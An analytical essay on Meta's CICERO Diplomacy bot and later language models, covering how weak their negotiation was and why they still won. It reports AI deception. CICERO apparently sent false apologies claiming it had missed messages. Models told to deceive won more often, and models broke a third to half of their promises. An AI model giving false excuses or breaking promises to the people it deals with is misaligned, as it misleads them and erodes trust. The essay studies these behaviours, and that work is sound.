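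Bakhtin and colleagues published an exchange over Venice as an example of failure. CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move one army west from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia into Venice. Italy said it was already planning to. Later, CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead. Italy protested that the move had been CICERO's idea, then agreed to hold and offered CICERO support into the Aegean Sea. CICERO answered, "In that case, we're all good! And yes please!"

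CICERO never acknowledged its earlier advice or explained what was wrong with it. If both messages were about the same turn, its objection also made little sense, because either plan would have put an Italian army in Venice. Italy kept the conversation going by giving way and changing the subject. One of the researchers was playing Italy and had reason to be patient with the bot. A league player might have concluded that Austria was careless or scheming.

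Meta's main example of a successful conversation comes from another test game, in which CICERO played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Meta explains that both had opened fairly neutrally, while Turkey had been more aggressive. Italy asked whether it should attack Turkey or head west. CICERO said either could work, but recommended a "lepanto", a well-known plan in which Italy carries an army east by sea to attack Turkey. It argued that the plan was especially strong because Turkey had committed so heavily against Russia. Italy agreed, provided Austria helped in 1902, and CICERO promised to help.

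This exchange is much better because Italy asks a real question, and CICERO answers with a recommendation and a reason that fits the board. But the two players don't settle what Austria's help will be, who will get Turkey's supply centres or how they will keep the peace between Venice and Trieste, neighbouring centres that belong to Italy and Austria. Experienced allies might leave these details until later, but CICERO had only a rough sketch of its spring 1902 moves when it made its promise, and that sketch came from a model that imitated people, not from its planner. CICERO probably did well here because people had discussed the lepanto many times in the games it learned from, so its language model had good examples to imitate.

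CICERO refers to Turkey as "he" throughout the exchange. Bakhtin and colleagues found that it overused masculine pronouns, which made up 75% of the pronouns they counted in its training messages, while feminine ones made up 1%. They warn that this could misgender players. Its language was otherwise rarely offensive. In a sample of about 1,300 unfiltered messages, the filters for insults and hostile language caught three, and also blocked some phrases that were merely rude. Rudeness is therefore unlikely to explain players' low enjoyment.

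### What people who knew CICERO said

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO and helped organise its part in the league, has given the most detailed account of how it negotiated. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their developers.

According to Zijlstra, CICERO generally stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a move the player would dislike. It also sometimes went silent when an ally rejected a plan CICERO strongly favoured and proposed one that suited it less. Human players often start bargaining at this point. If England wants support into Belgium and France offers support into Norway instead, England can ask for something extra or explain why Norway isn't enough. An ally who receives no reply doesn't know whether CICERO has accepted the offer, rejected it or missed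 it.

If CICERO still planned to cooperate with the player, it often began the next turn by apologizing, saying it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often accepted it as an honest mistake and kept cooperating. The excuse was presumably false, because CICERO reconsidered its plan whenever a message arrived.

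Dharna and colleagues present this as a strategy that CICERO learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. This is probably a misreading, because CICERO's practice games contained no messages, so it could not have learned from them that silence or apologies helped. Zijlstra himself gives a simpler explanation, which is that filters rejected CICERO's drafts and the apology was something people often write after a silence.

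Zijlstra says the filter against strategic blunders rejected every draft, but the version Bakhtin and colleagues describe removed only the worst three of eight, so other filters may have rejected the rest. If CICERO was planning an attack, for example, a friendly draft could fail the check that messages matched its plans. Zijlstra doesn't give figures for how often CICERO went silent or apologised, but he saw the system closely and had little reason to invent an unflattering habit.

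His colleague Andrew Goff was more positive. In one video on a Meta gameplay page, "Andrew and Adam" praise CICERO's use of honesty, and in another, CICERO suggests a better move to Adam. These clips are promotional, but one would expect CICERO to give good tactical advice because its planner was strong and searched for moves its partner might accept. In the team's December 2022 question session on Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO would also evaluate an unexpected move if a player suggested it, and play it if it was good.

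League players said little about their conversations with CICERO. In the same session, a user asked how Meta had found opponents of different abilities. A league player who called themselves "generally crap" replied that they had done better than CICERO twice and lost to it once. This player had no obvious stake in CICERO's reputation, but commented only on results and the standard of play.

In a reply to the same player, Goff wrote that the team had considered ways for CICERO to join the chat after a game, when players can explain their decisions and argue about what went wrong. Every solution "felt like we'd be faking it". A human could have written CICERO's messages, but the team saw no point in that. CICERO therefore presumably never told an opponent why, say, it had attacked as Austria in 1905.

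People who knew they were playing a bot could adapt to it, as the commentator CaptainMeme seems to have done in the filmed game against six bots. But he was also entertaining an audience, and one game is too little to show that his change in approach caused his improvement.

Jonathan May, who helped run the 24-game study, gave the harshest verdict. He told USC Viterbi that "if you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage". He said CICERO repeated things Diplomacy players had said before, and that its messages did not reflect what it was doing. May knows the data well, but his team had set out to challenge the view that CICERO had mastered communication, and a blunt remark to his university's press office supports that case.

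His verdict is too harsh as a description of single messages. Meta's experts judged that most unfiltered messages matched CICERO's plan, and May's own study found few broken commitments. He has a stronger case "over the game", because a player who reads twenty messages in a row may find that CICERO offers support but doesn't follow up, and gives advice but later withdraws it, with no sign of a long-term plan.

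### Why the talk stayed shallow

CICERO based each message on an intent, which was a set of planned orders. This worked well for requests such as "support my army into Burgundy". But the planner could not produce an intent to find out whether Russia had spoken to Turkey, reassure a nervous ally or explain last turn's attack, because none of these is an order.

Conditional offers were also difficult. If Germany wanted to tell France, "I'll stay out of the Ruhr if you leave Belgium," the intent could include both moves, but not what Germany would do if France refused. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the language model had little ability to discuss hypothetical situations. Three-way deals were difficult for a similar reason, since each intent covered only CICERO and the person it was writing to.

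The language model could still generate questions and reasons because it had learned from the messages of human players, who use both. CICERO could use the answers when it updated its plan, but it could not work out in advance whether a question was worth asking.

The filter for strategic blunders shows why. It gave each draft message m the score

V(m) = u(a, π_m)

where a is the set of orders CICERO already planned to give, π_m is its forecast of the recipient's orders after reading the message, and u is CICERO's expected result. The score therefore gives credit to a message that changes what the recipient will do. It gives no credit to a message that would help CICERO choose better orders of its own.

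Suppose CICERO plays Germany and estimates a 50% chance that France will attack Munich. If it sends its army away, its expected score is 0.20 if France stays back and 0.10 if France attacks, for an average of 0.15. If it defends, its expected score is 0.16 in either case, so it plans to defend. Now suppose it could ask France and get an honest answer. Half the time it would learn that it could safely leave and score 0.20, and half the time it would defend and score 0.16, for an average of 0.18. Asking would therefore raise its expected score by 0.02, but the filter scores the question as if Germany will defend whatever France replies, so it gives the question no value.

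In this example, CICERO might still ask France because a person in that position would, but it might just as easily write about something else. A skilled negotiator chooses questions based on what the answers will reveal, and may also share a secret to see how someone reacts.

CICERO also did not account for how its messages might affect later turns, so it could write friendly messages to players who wanted to build trust, but it had no plan to earn or use that trust.

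CICERO also had a short memory for conversations. Its language model could take in 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, and these had to include the board and recent orders as well as the messages. Emily Dinan of Meta's team said in the Reddit session that this typically covered only a few turns of conversation. If a player reminded CICERO of a promise from several game years earlier, the promise might no longer be in the model's input.

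The model that determined whether CICERO sent a message took the board and the conversation as input, but not CICERO's intent, so CICERO might stay quiet when its plan required cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues added two rules to compensate. CICERO tried to write to every player at the start of each turn in the first two years, and after that to anyone with whom its initial plan involved a support, a convoy or a joint attack. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of later turns, but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages. These rules made CICERO more talkative, but contacting players for the sake of a particular move could easily have added to the sense that it was only interested in transactions.

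The published tests suggest that CICERO's filters did little to make its conversation dull by removing complicated messages. The filters against nonsense reduced the median length of messages by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. An expert who reviewed the filter for messages that didn't match CICERO's plans said the messages it removed were either bad dialogue or "generic waffle".

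### Did short turns hide the weakness?

Meta's team originally planned to test CICERO in games with 24-hour turns. Dinan said they switched to five-minute turns because slow games can take months, which kept them from collecting enough results. People send about as many messages in the slower games, she said, but the messages are much longer and probably more complex. Players would also have more time to question CICERO's mistakes, which could lead it to make more.

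The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, raises the same point as an objection, arguing that five-minute turns favour computers because they leave less room for negotiation, and that people might still dominate a longer version of the game. Goff thought that turns of 15 to 30 minutes might be the hardest, since they would combine longer, more complex messages with rapid tactical discussion. The team would also have needed to make CICERO's habits less strange in very slow games, because a player who answers within five minutes at any hour "would not feel right at all".

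The time limit caused some of the weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO plan only the current turn, partly to save computing time and partly because they thought detailed plans for later turns mattered less when the future was so uncertain. With more time, CICERO could have based its talk about next year on a proper plan.

CICERO had time to send more messages than it did, so slow writing was not its main constraint. With a separate machine for each opponent, it usually needed 10 to 30 seconds per message. Even at 30 seconds each, it could have written about ten messages to each opponent in a five-minute turn, but it usually sent only one or two. More time would not have enabled it to account for what it could learn by asking a question, or to think about a relationship years ahead, because it wasn't designed to do either.

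Short turns probably made these gaps harder to notice because they kept human conversation shallow too. In the 24-game study, people sent each other only about one message per turn, even with ten minutes to talk. At that pace, "Sure, I'll support you" is a normal reply from anyone. In a slow game, a person might add several paragraphs about what to do if Russia objects, and expect an equally thoughtful response.

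Researchers could test this by having the same group play CICERO with turns of five minutes, 30 minutes and a day, and rate every conversation. If extra time improved the ratings for human partners much more than those for CICERO, short turns had been making CICERO's weakness harder to notice. If both improved equally, the players in the 24-game study may have been reacting largely to the time pressure.

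## If its talk was weaker, why did CICERO win?

CICERO probably won because it planned its moves better than most of its opponents and talked well enough to find allies. A similar planner beat most people even in games without messages. Nobody seems to have published a test of how CICERO does against people when its messages are restricted, so it is still uncertain how much its talk helped.

### How good were the league results?

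CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points over its 40 league games, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. The opponents' average follows directly from CICERO's, because the points in each game add up to 100% and the other six players share what CICERO doesn't take.

Luck could have had a large effect on CICERO's average score over only 40 games. The average score of Diplodocus, Meta's bot for no-press Diplomacy, had a standard error of four percentage points over 50 games against people. If CICERO's scores varied as much from game to game, the 95% confidence interval for its average would run from about 17% to 35%. CICERO was almost certainly better than the average league player, but 40 games are too few to show whether it was slightly better or among the best.

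CICERO came 10th of 83 players. Six of the nine people above it had played only one of the 40 games, so a single good result was enough to put them there. Among the 46 players with more than one game, CICERO came fourth, which is the basis for Meta's statement that it ranked in the top 10%. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

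CICERO also won an eight-game tournament held as part of the league. The 21 participants could play up to six games each, and only their best three results counted, so those who played more than three could drop their worst results. Only six participants played five or more games. Winning under these rules adds little to the evidence from the full 40 games, which include the tournament.

### Where CICERO beat people in the 24-game study

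Copies of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but they also held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games on average if all players had been equally good. With equally good players, CICERO would win 20 or more games only about 1% of the time, so its advantage is probably real. Seats played by CICERO won about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for seats played by humans.

The conditions also favoured CICERO, because people had to mark every message while they negotiated and it did not.

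Wongkamjan and colleagues report how many supply centres people and CICERO held on average at the end, depending on which power they played.

| Power | People | CICERO | CICERO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

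CICERO did better than human players with every power, but Austria and Turkey account for two-thirds of its total lead. The average person playing either of them lost about two of their three starting centres. People playing France more than doubled their starting three and came close to CICERO's result.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people kept up with CICERO when playing powers that need careful coordination of armies and fleets, such as Italy, and fell behind when playing simpler ones, such as Austria, which has little coastline. Turkey doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also needs fleets to expand. The averages are also based on only about ten human games for most powers, so a few early collapses could have changed them a lot.

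Austria's result is odd if people's strength was negotiation, because Austria sits between Italy, Russia and Turkey and usually has to talk at least one of them out of attacking. In these games most of those neighbours were copies of CICERO, which people found hard to persuade. A person playing Austria may have been unable to negotiate the agreements Austria normally needs to survive.

CICERO's record was less impressive in a follow-up by the same group. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 games with 41 people, of which CICERO won eight. If each person played only one game and all players were equally good, CICERO would be expected to win about six, and would win eight or more about one time in five. But in these games CICERO was advising the people during many of their turns, which should have narrowed the gap between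 them.

### What happened when CICERO talked to itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of communication by having seven copies of CICERO play each other in 180 games. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three talkers used CICERO's normal language. In another 60, they could send only messages that the researchers' software could interpret as about game actions. In the last 60, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched for the year and for the powers of the sender and recipient.

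The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the power played affected the number of centres each copy held after 14 movement turns. Messages limited to game actions did best, adding 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the second effect was 14 times as large, and conclude that CICERO's ability to communicate "plays no clear role in its win rate".

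Communication may matter more than the comparison with France suggests. Even a small advantage from it is worth having, because players can choose what to say but not which power they play. The top of the interval, 0.9 centres, would also be a substantial gain, since the average player finishes with just under five.

More importantly, the figure of 0.2 compares sensible messages with random ones, so it doesn't show what CICERO would lose by saying nothing. Each talker also had only two other players who could reply, which limited the alliances it could make.

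### What happened when Meta changed the listeners

Meta's team had run a different set of simulations, in which one agent played against six copies of another. They ran 280 games for each combination, 40 with the single agent playing each power, and stopped each game at the end of 1908. The table shows the single agent's average score, taken from the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues. An agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%.

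| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO sending no messages | 13.7% | Not reported |
| CICERO neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO with a weaker model for judging positions | 25.8% | 8.2% |
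| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against imitation agents, CICERO scored higher the more it talked. When silent, it was about average despite its strong planner. It scored more than twice as much with its normal messaging, and took half the points when it was very talkative. The content of its messages made no visible difference. Removing its intents and filters did not lower its score and may even have raised it by letting more messages through, because imitation agents respond mainly to how often a player writes.

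Meta used the talkative setting in the league. People can tell a useful proposal from chatter, which the imitation agents apparently could not do, so it doesn't follow that CICERO won there by flooding people with messages.

Against six CICEROs, sending four times as many messages raised the score by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. This agrees with the 180-game test, where the content of the messages hardly mattered. In both cases CICERO received the messages, and its forecasts depend on each player's interests as well as on what they write.

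Communication still had some value, even among copies of CICERO. When Meta stopped one copy from sending or reading messages while the other six could all negotiate with each other, that copy scored 10.5%. This was over a quarter less than its equal share, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The result doesn't contradict the 180-game test, which compared different kinds of talk.

Meta's result doesn't show whether the isolated copy was hurt more by being unable to send messages or by being unable to read them. Against imitation agents, a CICERO that sent no messages did about three points better if it could still read the ones it received. This suggests that reading messages helped on its own, but the difference could be due to chance.

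None of these games can show how much talking helps against people, because imitation agents are much too easy to win over with friendly messages and CICERO is unusually hard to persuade. A person might enjoy a joke, resent being ignored, ask why an ally changed its mind or stop cooperating after a few contradictory messages. If CICERO had sent people random messages from old games, they would have noticed at once, and the messages would probably have hurt it more than silence.

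### How far planning could take a silent player

The best evidence for the planner comes from games without talk. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a 200-game tournament between bots and 62 people. Each game had one bot and six people, who knew that a bot was playing but not which power it had. Two versions of a bot called Diplodocus played 50 games each, with average scores of 27% and 26%, almost the same as CICERO's 25.8% in the league.

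Diplodocus chooses moves much as CICERO does, weighing up to 30 likely sets of orders for each power every turn. Their similar scores suggest that this kind of planning could account for most of CICERO's advantage over people. But the scores come from different players under different rules, so they aren't conclusive on their own.

Winning took more than skill at calculation. Another bot in the same tournament, DORA, had learned only by playing against itself and averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share. Meta's researchers had earlier found that a bot trained this way was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned how human allies behave. Diplodocus's planner worked better because it stayed close enough to human play to predict people and be predictable to them.

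Silent players can also negotiate a little through their moves. Markus Zijlstra, the expert who worked on CICERO, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus took one of Zijlstra's home centres, then repeatedly supported his units where they stood, which served no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer to work together and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. After watching the bot, Zijlstra also became more willing, when attacked, to give up home centres and push into areas that are easier to defend, such as Scandinavia.

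These games don't show that CICERO could have won the league without speaking. In no-press Diplomacy, silence isn't a disadvantage because everyone is silent. In a normal game, the other six can arrange supports, share information and agree to attack the one player who never replies. CICERO may have needed its messages to avoid being left out, even if most of its edge came from its moves.

Meta's simulations fit this explanation. When the team replaced the model that CICERO used to judge positions with one trained only on human games, CICERO's score fell by about six points against both kinds of opponent. An imitation agent that could talk but not plan scored only 4.5% against six CICEROs, and sending more messages barely helped it.

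There is also some evidence that CICERO's messages gave it a small advantage over people. Conversation increased the number of supports it coordinated in the league, and Zijlstra reports that by apologizing for missed messages, it often kept an ally it had just disappointed. He also thinks its honesty made strategic sense, because each lie a player tells makes the next one less likely to work. A player could gain these advantages without being as persuasive as a good human negotiator.

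### What happened when people borrowed its moves

Gu and colleagues separated CICERO's moves from its messages in another way, by offering them to human players as advice. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The researchers estimated how each kind of advice affected how many centres the player gained.

Players did best with advice on both moves and messages, and somewhat less well with advice on moves alone. Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results. The differences were small. The researchers estimated the effect of having no advice at about −0.05 centres a turn.

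This fits the idea that CICERO's strength lay in its moves, and that its messages were useful mainly when they accompanied a plan. But it is weak evidence about the messages themselves, because players rarely used them. Beginners accepted 6.3% of the suggested messages and experienced players 3.4%. Beginners accepted about a third of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 6.4%.

The beginners still did surprisingly well, given that they had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules. In the five games where beginners received both kinds of advice, only one was eliminated, although three or four players usually are. In the other four games, the beginners finished with more centres than they started with. Some of this may be luck in so few games, but beginners probably couldn't have survived against experienced players and several copies of CICERO unless the advice helped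 them a lot.

### Speed, the end date and the opposition

Short turns favour a computer that can compare many sets of orders in seconds. A person with eight units has to choose eight orders, check them against what several neighbours might do and answer messages in the meantime, whereas CICERO did not have to stop calculating to talk.

Time pressure probably helped CICERO, but messages weren't the only demand on people's attention. People who played against Diplodocus had the same five minutes per turn and no messages to answer, yet they still did worse than the bot on average. In the 24-game study, people had twice as long as in the league and CICERO kept winning, although filling in extra forms took some of that time. Neither study gave people the hours or days that many online games allow, so CICERO's lead could shrink a lot in slower games.

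The league's fixed end date may also have helped, because a player could attack an ally on the final turn without fearing revenge, and CICERO's planner had no reluctance to do so. The scoring made such attacks more valuable, since each extra centre was worth more to a player who already had many.

The Diplodocus tournament suggests that the fixed end date was not essential. Its games had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance each year from 1913. Players knew these odds but not the actual end date, and Diplodocus still came out ahead. A longer game might have been harder for CICERO, because reaching 18 centres usually means overcoming players who have united to stop the leader. The league rewarded CICERO for its size in 1908, whether or not it could have gone on to reach 18 centres.

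Weak opponents raised CICERO's league score. Meta's list of scores allows a rough check. The 18 people who played at least five games averaged 14.4%, weighted by the number of games each played, while the other 64 averaged 10.0%. CICERO scored about 2.1 times the average for all human players, but about 1.8 times the average for these 18 regulars.

That is still a clear lead, and weak play by occasional participants can't explain all of it. But regular players are not necessarily experts. In the 24-game study, Wongkamjan and colleagues write that CICERO also won against top players, but they don't break down the results by ability. CICERO's record supports the claim that it was a strong player at fast Diplomacy, but doesn't show how it would do against six of the world's best players.

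### The experiment that would settle it

To find out what CICERO's talk was worth, researchers would have to change its messages while keeping its planner and its human opponents the same. Each game should have one CICERO and six people, so that copies of the bot can't affect each other. The researchers would randomly assign CICERO to one of three versions, without telling the players which:

- It talks normally.
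- It sends only messages about moves, such as a request for support.
- It reads messages but never sends any.

If all three versions scored about the same, the planner would account for nearly all of CICERO's success. If only the silent one did badly, CICERO would have needed conversation to arrange moves, but the friendly remarks and explanations around its proposals would have added little. If the version limited to moves also did badly, the remarks and explanations would have helped more than the 180-game test suggests. In a fourth version, an expert could write the messages while CICERO chose the orders, which would show how much CICERO might have gained from better conversation.

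Restricting the messages would create a new problem. A player who writes only about moves may seem like a machine, and the other players might treat CICERO worse for that reason alone. To account for this, the researchers would need to ask players which opponent they thought was the bot and compare results among those who guessed wrong.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned part of this experiment. They intended to run five to ten more games with the same set-up, but with CICERO limited to messages about game actions, and see whether it still won as often. They do not appear to have published the results. In the group's next games with people, Gu and colleagues tested advice. In a 2025 paper on deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues used CICERO's estimates of future rewards to look for lies in existing games. Wongkamjan's publication list from July 2025 includes both papers but none on restricted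 messages.

Ten games would have been too few in any case. With the same share of seats as before, a CICERO with no advantage would win eight or more of ten games about 15% of the time. If scores varied as much as they did for Diplodocus, researchers would need more than 100 games with each version to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point drop. The 2024 study paid each player $70 a game. At that rate, paying six people in each of 100 games would cost $42,000 per version.

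## Do other Diplomacy-playing language models show the same gap?

Later language models also negotiate differently from people, but the evidence that they share CICERO's mix of strong moves and weaker talk is weak. In a 2026 study of a simpler conquest game, the best model won about as often as people did, although it bargained less hard. In Diplomacy itself, two 2025 studies found that strong models lost most or all of their lead over other models when players could send messages. Both studies used only AI opponents, and the strong models may have lost their lead because they were too peaceful rather than because they were bad at talking.

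### A 2026 study with human opponents

For *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 students and faculty members at their university, who played 82 games against language models. In the game, a variant of the board game Risk, four players share a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. As in Diplomacy, players can break any agreement. They can also help an opponent by sending troops.

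One person played against three models in each game. The researchers used six models, ranging from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini. They then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with a model replacing the person.

| | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
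| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People won nearly twice as often as the average model and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because there were so few games, the margin of error on the comparison with Gemini is about 15 percentage points either way, so either people or Gemini could still be clearly better.

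People were much tougher negotiators. They promised troops in about one of every 16 deals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about half. The paper's introduction says people closed 73.5% of their negotiations, but the figure elsewhere is 83.5%, so one of the two must be wrong. The abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the models, but only the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant.

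No game included two people, so the study can't show whether people negotiate this way with each other. Its participants may have treated machines worse than they would have treated a person, since players in the 24-game study lied to CICERO more often than to other humans.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away more in negotiations than people did but won about as often. It may have made up for these concessions with better moves, which would resemble CICERO's pattern, or the concessions may have gained it useful allies.

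Negotiating softly seems to have lowered the average model's win rate. When the researchers told the models to negotiate more aggressively, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9% over 162 starting positions. Telling them to seek more troops from opponents had the same effect, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. The researchers tested five changes, and a strict correction for multiple tests would leave none of the results significant. But all three instructions meant to improve the models' play raised their win rate, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

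This suggests that the models could already bargain harder but mostly didn't. CICERO, by contrast, was limited by its planner, which couldn't work out whether asking a question or making a threat was worthwhile. However, the improved models were playing against other models, which accept most offers, and a person might have refused to deal.

O'Neill and colleagues also barred one model from negotiating while its three opponents kept negotiating, and its win rate fell to 12.3%. CICERO also did worse when Meta stopped it from talking to six copies of itself that could still talk to each other. Silence should hurt a player more in the new game than in Diplomacy, because the researchers simplified the map to make planning matter less and talk matter more. For the same reason, their results can't show how much better a model's moves would be than its negotiation in Diplomacy.

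### What talk does for human players

Li and colleagues analysed 4,000 human games and found that all eight negotiation tactics they labelled correlated positively with gaining supply centres. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24) and weakest for sharing personal thoughts, but even discussing moves accounts for only about 6% of the variance in players' gains (0.24 squared).

Some of these links reversed when the researchers controlled for how much each player wrote. Discussing moves and building rapport were still linked to larger gains, but reassuring people, giving reasons and sharing information about other players were linked to smaller ones.

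Reassuring a neighbour seems unlikely to make a player lose centres. Players may offer reassurance mostly when an alliance is already in trouble, or when they are about to attack. The positive links may not be causal either. If Germany can easily take Sweden next turn, it has a good reason to write to England about Sweden, and it will gain the centre whether or not the message helps.

Comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres partly addresses this problem. Among players with five centres, winners used about 60% more negotiation tactics. But a player with five centres may be secure or about to collapse, and a skilled player may both plan better and write more. To measure the effect of negotiation, researchers would have to change how some players negotiate and keep everything else the same.

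### Do models write like human players?

Li and colleagues also had three small open language models write a reply to the last message in each of 1,000 negotiations from past human games. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, the largest, with 24 billion parameters. All three are weak compared with the leading models of late 2026.

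Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics. The DeepSeek-trained model was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. Its replies often praised the alliance without proposing any orders. None of the models matched people well on reassurance or personal thoughts, and all showed less rapport than people did.

The models often talked about partnership. Words about social ties, commitment and authority were 1.4 to 2 times as common in their messages as in human ones. A typical line was "Let us continue to work together", whereas one human player wrote, "as long as they die, I'm content". Human players also hedged and went back over old agreements, while the models tended to sound certain. CICERO had almost the opposite fault, since its messages sounded like a human player's but were mostly about the next move.

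The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 messages from human negotiations that came before a gain in centres. This brought the models' use of the eight tactics slightly closer to people's. One measure of the distance fell by 2.2% for the DeepSeek-trained model and 0.7% for Magistral. Their use of rapport, compliments and apologies improved most.

The models' word choice hardly changed, and by some measures it moved away from human usage. Li and colleagues note, without explaining why, that they swapped the values for the original and retrained models, so even the direction of these small changes is uncertain.

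A more human style did not guarantee a sensible proposal. In one published example, a retrained model generated an offer to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, neither of which is possible in a single turn. None of these models played a game, so nobody knows whether the training would have won them more centres or allies.

### Strong models with and without messages

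In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. They were most interested in o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. One model could control several powers, so each game had between two and five players. The table shows how many supply centres the tested model held at the end, first without messages and then with them.

| Players | Powers the tested model controlled | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
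|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia and Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia and Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1 did best in every row without messages, and GPT-4o did best in every row with them. When messages were allowed, o1's total over the four settings fell from 79 centres to 39, while the totals for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rose slightly.

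Each pair of numbers comes from only two games, one with messages and one without. A single early collapse can decide a game of Diplomacy, so these results can't show how large the effect is. They are better evidence that there was an effect, because o1 did worse in all four settings.

o1's moves succeeded more often in games with messages, which doesn't seem to fit Yao and colleagues' suggestion that social interaction disrupted its reasoning. Across the four settings, 85% of its moves succeeded with messages, compared with 75% without, and the success rate of its attacks rose from 52% to 80%. The number of attacks changed most, falling from 141 in the silent games to 45 in the games with messages. Having fewer units explains part of this drop, but attacks fell by 68% and moves overall by only 41%.

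The messages o1 wrote also suggest that it was too peaceful. In a separate test with six models, o1 urged peace about nine times as often as conflict, the highest ratio of the six. The others accepted 67% of its proposals, also the highest acceptance rate. By that measure o1 was a good negotiator, but it may have made peace with neighbours it should have attacked.

This can't fully explain the two-player game, where o1 and GPT-4o had no one else to ally with and any centre one gained was unavailable to the other. o1 would have been sensible to ignore GPT-4o's messages and play as it had without them, but it finished with 15 centres instead of 27. GPT-4o may have talked o1 into bad moves, the extra text may have distracted o1, or o1 may just have had a bad game.

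In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) played more games under more consistent conditions. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, and every game ended by 1925. The score adds the years France survived, its final supply centres and a bonus for winning early. For example, surviving to 1925 with 15 centres earns 40 points.

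In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The 2.45-point drop is not statistically significant either, so it isn't enough to conclude that negotiation wiped out o3's advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, calculated from the two p-values, runs from about −3 to 8, meaning that messages could have cut o3's lead by about eight points or increased it by about three.

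Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relationships held it back. Other powers usually became less friendly toward a player as its army grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with them even when its army was large. Kimi-K2 was less popular. A player on good terms with many others may be reluctant to take their territory, and o3 had no such relationships to protect when it played without messages.

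If this is right, o3 may have passed up gains to keep its allies, whereas CICERO would drop an ally for a modest gain. Both 2025 studies would then have found models that were too cooperative to make full use of their planning. Much stronger models than o1 and o3 now exist and may not have this problem.

### Why AI opponents are a poor substitute for people

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify promises that four models made while playing France, in eight games per model, and to check those promises against the models' next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models broke promises of support far more often than promises to stay neutral. The researchers saw this as a sign that the models understood which promises required a sacrifice to keep.

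Some of these betrayals may have been unintentional, because general-purpose models often wrote invalid support orders and a failure to act counted as a broken promise. A human ally who lost a centre to such an error would probably have minded it as much as a deliberate betrayal.

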